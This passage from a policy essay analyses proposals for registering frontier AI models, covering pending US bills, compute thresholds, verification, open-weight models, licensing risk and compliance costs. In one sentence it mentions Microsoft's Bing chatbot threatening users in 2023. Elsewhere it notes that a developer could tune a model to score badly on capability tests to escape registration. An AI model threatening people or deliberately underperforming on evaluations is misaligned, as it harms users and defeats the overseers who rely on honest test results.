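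| New York | In published reports | For incidents and internal risks | Apparently, for developers that have not filed | Several |

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but it had several proposals before it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, they introduced its core provisions as H.R. 9925.

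The "Registration and disclosure" subsection of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file at the Commerce Department. A developer is "large" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and has, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The statement would give the company's names and addresses, its contacts and its owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a private company. The department would publish a list of the companies that had filed, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office calls a "public registry of filed developers".

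The July bill would create a registry of companies, like New York's, and collect information about their models separately. Developers would publish a report on each new model by the day they deployed it, covering its uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and would send the department an unredacted copy of anything they blacked out. Large developers would also report on the risks of internal models every three months. None of these documents would have to state a model's size, training methods or training data, which the 2023 essay proposed including in every registry entry.

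The ban would apply only to developers, so customers would have nothing to check. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which would be a small expense for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI. The bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day and its provision for court orders also cover the section that contains the registration duty, and they might be the stronger deterrent.

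Another provision resembles Hadfield's off-switch. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including one in internal use, after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Hadfield's version would act faster, but she does not set out comparable protections for the developer.

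*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, welcomed "the first federal registry of frontier developers" and asked Congress to extend it to every company above the compute threshold, whatever its budget. It also objected that officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. This is a serious flaw, because some models below 10²⁶ FLOP have already advanced the frontier, and the department could not lower the threshold to include them.

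The *FRONTIER Act* was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan (2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Another House bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities, PYMNTS reported in June in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Stan does not mention a registry among the draft's features.

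The debate has since moved towards stricter control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills under consideration on 4 December, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

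Hashim and colleagues don't mention a registry in any of the three. A licensing agency would have little need for a separate one, because it would learn about each model from the application. The same goes for the government testers under the SAFE AI Act, though most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The White House has moved in the same direction without a new statute. In June 2026 it set up voluntary reviews, in which developers could submit frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Voluntary reviews give officials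 an early look at new models, but the next president could end them as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting order. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

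## Objections and replies

Cuéllar co-wrote both the 2023 essay and its most detailed criticism, a 2024 article by Guha and colleagues in the *George Washington Law Review*. They ask whether people could comply with each proposed AI rule, and whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. They think registration fills gaps in officials' knowledge well but is expensive to run, so a government should first establish that a lack of information is what keeps it from regulating well.

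### Do thresholds track risk?

A registry needs a rule about which models to include, and Guha and colleagues find fault with each candidate rule. If the law covers models with dangerous capabilities, officials must be able to measure them, and researchers have not agreed on how. People can also add capabilities after release by training a model further, prompting it better or connecting it to other software, so officials might exempt a model that later qualifies. A model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions, and a developer who wants to avoid registration can adjust a model to score badly. Size and compute are easier to measure, but better methods let small models do what only large ones could do before.

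Guha and colleagues also doubt that registering language models is the right response to bioweapons. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which named four possible pandemic pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers in passages from Wikipedia and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and materials. Their point was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but it is weak evidence about models three years newer, and officials can repeat the comparison only for models they know about.

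Sara Hooker, who then ran a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made the fullest case against compute thresholds. She and Hadfield had both signed the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number, and that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion.

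The example is weaker than it seems because it compares parameters, not compute. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual approximation, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. Both models are also far below the general thresholds Hooker criticises. Still, Falcon used more compute and was the less capable model, which is awkward for any rule that depends on a single number.

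Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and would not use it alone to decide which safety measures a company must take. They want officials to use it as a first filter when choosing which models to look at. A developer can estimate compute cheaply before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without revealing secrets. This defence suits registration well, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would only have to do some paperwork.

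A registry does less about dangerous models below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, while its actual training compute stayed below the 2024 design's main threshold. Users can also give a model more computation for each answer. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this might make a model as capable as those above the threshold, though the gains eventually flatten out. Counting that computation would make the duty to register depend on how people use the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one.

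A fixed compute threshold could miss the models officials most want to see and still cover dozens of others. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed that figure by the end of 2028. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could defend thresholds on the grounds that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

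Hadfield best answers Hooker by arguing that the threshold marks the limit of the state's knowledge and can move, but this leaves open whether it should go up or down. Heim and Koessler note that better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models above it are fairly safe is a reason to raise it. Hooker proposes that the threshold adjust automatically to cover a top percentage of each year's models, ranked on several measures. To calculate that percentage, officials would need figures for all the models, including those nobody has to register.

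Another option is to regulate developers instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Ball had already called compute thresholds "a poor tool for policymakers" in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It is easier to identify a company that spends a billion dollars on AI than to work out how much compute each of its models used, and a duty on the company can cover everything it builds. But customers could not look up individual models in a registry that listed only companies, and the registry would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring companies that spend above a set amount to register each of their main models. This would include the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

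### Can an agency check the entries?

An agency can check that a registration form is complete much more easily than it can check that the form is accurate. Guha and colleagues note that verifying some claims about a model requires an in-depth audit, which an agency may lack the legal power and staff to conduct. They also worry about the number of models, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 when they wrote. This second objection is a good argument against a broad registry, but it matters much less for one that covers a few dozen models.

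The most striking evidence that Guha and colleagues cite comes from medicine. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results to a federal database. According to a 2020 investigation in the journal *Science*, sponsors had broken the reporting rules in almost 55% of a sample of trials. They could in theory owe thousands of dollars for each day of delay, but officials had avoided punishing them.

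The failure to report clinical trial results shows that people ignore a duty when nobody enforces the penalty. It doesn't show that a model registry would do as badly, because there are tens of thousands of trials but so few frontier developers that an official could telephone them all in a week. Reporting results is also more like the registry's twice-yearly updates than its first entry. But the trial database is public, so a journalist could count the violations, and nobody outside the government could do that with a confidential model registry.

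Clinical trial registration also offers some support for enforcement by customers. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that sponsors had not registered, and registrations rose by almost three-quarters in five months. Sponsors wanted to publish in those journals, much as AI developers would want to sell to business customers under the registry.

Guha and colleagues also cite a more encouraging study by their co-author Colleen Honigsberg, which found that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements took effect. They suggest that AI developers might likewise improve their internal compliance and testing. But a fund manager who registers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission also becomes subject to inspections and compliance rules. The study is therefore evidence for registration with supervision, and doesn't isolate the effect of filing.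 The 2024 registry design doesn't include inspections at first.

Compute figures and safety test results would be easier to verify than the other entries. Cloud providers could confirm the compute figure, unless the developer owns its data centres. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register the data, measures and method of each safety test before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials. This would make it harder to report only the flattering results.

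Checking entries does not help with models that developers deliberately keep below the threshold. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just within the limit. Guha and colleagues observe that such behaviour sometimes serves a rule's purpose, because the company has avoided making the product that worried officials. That may be true of a rule meant to limit danger, but if the purpose is to learn about the frontier, a company that stops just short of the threshold defeats it.

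### Which models would escape?

Hadfield's view that open-weight models are too small to count as frontier models is already hard to defend. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

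Kimi K3.1 Pro is surely past the threshold that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under the 2024 design, whether it had to be registered would depend on its compute, data and size, or on whether officials thought its hacking score demonstrated a dangerous ability. Hadfield could reply that the frontier has advanced and that open-weight models remain some months behind it. Officials can also download an open-weight model and test it themselves, so they need a filing less, although they would still learn about the training data from one.

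Registration is harder to enforce through customers when a foreign company gives away an open-weight model than when it sells access. The company may earn nothing from the American firms that run the model on their own computers, so the penalty for not registering would fall mainly on those firms. The law could let these firms register the model instead, but they would know little about how the developer trained it.

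Claude Mythos Preview raises a different problem. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Officials would want to know about such a model.

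The 2023 essay would have made it unlawful to "deploy or use the services of an unregistered model". If Mythos was above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to register it before its partners could use it. The 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before a developer gives "members of the public" access. A group of chosen organisations is probably not the public, so Anthropic could have waited until June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. But the report would also require businesses to check that any model above the thresholds is registered. Taken literally, its rules would allow Anthropic to leave Mythos unregistered but would penalise its partners for using it.

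The 2024 design misses models that only their developer uses. The 2023 ban might cover them, but the essay explains the ban in terms of people who buy a model's services. A simple fix would be to require a provisional registry entry as soon as a company uses a model for its ordinary work or gives any outsider access.

### Does registration become licensing?

McKernon and colleagues write that they do not intend the registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They then list rules that it could support, including licensing, compulsory outside evaluations, audits, limits on access to the most powerful models and mandatory off-switches. Their denial covers only excessive regulation, so it may not reassure suspicious readers. The 2023 essay was more open about licensing as a possible next step.

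Whatever anyone's motives, critics have reason to suspect that a registry could lead to government approval requirements. Hadfield cites pesticides and medical devices as precedents for registering AI models. Guha and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits, and the Food and Drug Administration can require approval of riskier medical devices before sale.

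The off-switch and the ban on unregistered use would make such a change easy, because an agency could use them to put great pressure on a developer without writing down a safety standard.

Supporters can reply that the agency would need a new law to reject a complete filing. Recent American experience is mildly reassuring. Biden's reporting rule did not turn into licensing before Trump rescinded it, and Senator Schiff proposed an approval requirement when there was no federal registry to build on, so blocking a registry wouldn't block licensing. China is the counterexample, since companies there wait for the regulator to accept their filings. A registry law could guard against this by making registration automatic once an entry is complete and giving developers a prompt hearing after any suspension.

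Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would fail because training costs keep falling, so more people could build capable models without permission. Their argument also applies to registration, but less strongly. A licensing system meant to keep dangerous models out of circulation may fail if even one escapes it, while a registry that misses one model still gives officials information about the others.

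Some opponents of regulation would delay even a filing requirement. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand the additional risks of AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that waiting makes the evidence harder to get, because companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on the incident. Casper et al. distinguish rules that produce information, such as registration, from rules about what companies may build, and see little downside to rules that produce information. This is a good argument for a filing duty, but it doesn't justify an off-switch, which controls what people may use.

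### Who bears the cost?

Guha and colleagues warn that burdensome registration would favour large companies. A compute threshold limits this problem, because a developer who can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP can also afford the cost of registering it. But Heim and Koessler note that cheaper computing and better methods bring smaller developers above a fixed threshold over time. Lowering the threshold to keep up with capabilities would make these developers register sooner, so a government that wants to miss fewer dangerous models has to burden more small companies.

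The registry could cover researchers in two ways. A university biology project might reach the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for dangerous fields. A laboratory that adjusts a large open-weight model might also find that it must register the result as a new model, since McKernon and colleagues count further training towards the total compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because so many people later modify the same model.

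Guha and colleagues argue that much of our knowledge of large models comes from open research, so a registry that slowed this work would leave officials knowing less. One of them, Percy Liang, also co-founded Together AI, which Casper and colleagues list among the companies that future AI rules might affect. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Exempting researchers who modify an already registered model would address much of the objection.

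Large developers have more to fear from leaks. A registry would hold descriptions of every frontier model's design, security and test results, so one break-in could expose information about all the companies, though not the models themselves. McKernon and colleagues add that leaked details could encourage developers to race one another and neglect safety. The main protection they propose is to collect only what officials need, which is a reason for caution about Hadfield's later request for the sources of training data.

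Rivals might be able to get registry information without stealing it, by filing requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. Guha and colleagues, writing about disclosure rules, cite scholars who think the act has largely become a form of legalised corporate espionage. In one study, financial analysts used requests under the act to improve their stock predictions for healthcare companies. The act exempts trade secrets, but a registry law should still state which parts of an entry are exempt.

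Developers could also challenge the filing requirement in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report compute confidentially should be easier to defend, because a compute figure is much further from an opinion, but a requirement to describe a model's risks might be more vulnerable.

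Trade secrets raise a separate constitutional issue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide registration case, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. A company that files knowing the government may publish the information has a much weaker claim. The ruling therefore doesn't prevent a confidential registry, but it could make publishing the old filings expensive for a later government.

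Guha and colleagues would rather put the effort into incident reports and independent audits. In their Stanford HAI brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), they argue that these would inform the government without drastically increasing its capacity. But officials who receive an incident report need to know which model it concerns and whether other reports concern the same one. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that registration provides a way to identify models for this purpose. Their preferred system would therefore work better with at least a basic list of models and developers, which is also the cheapest part of a registry to build.
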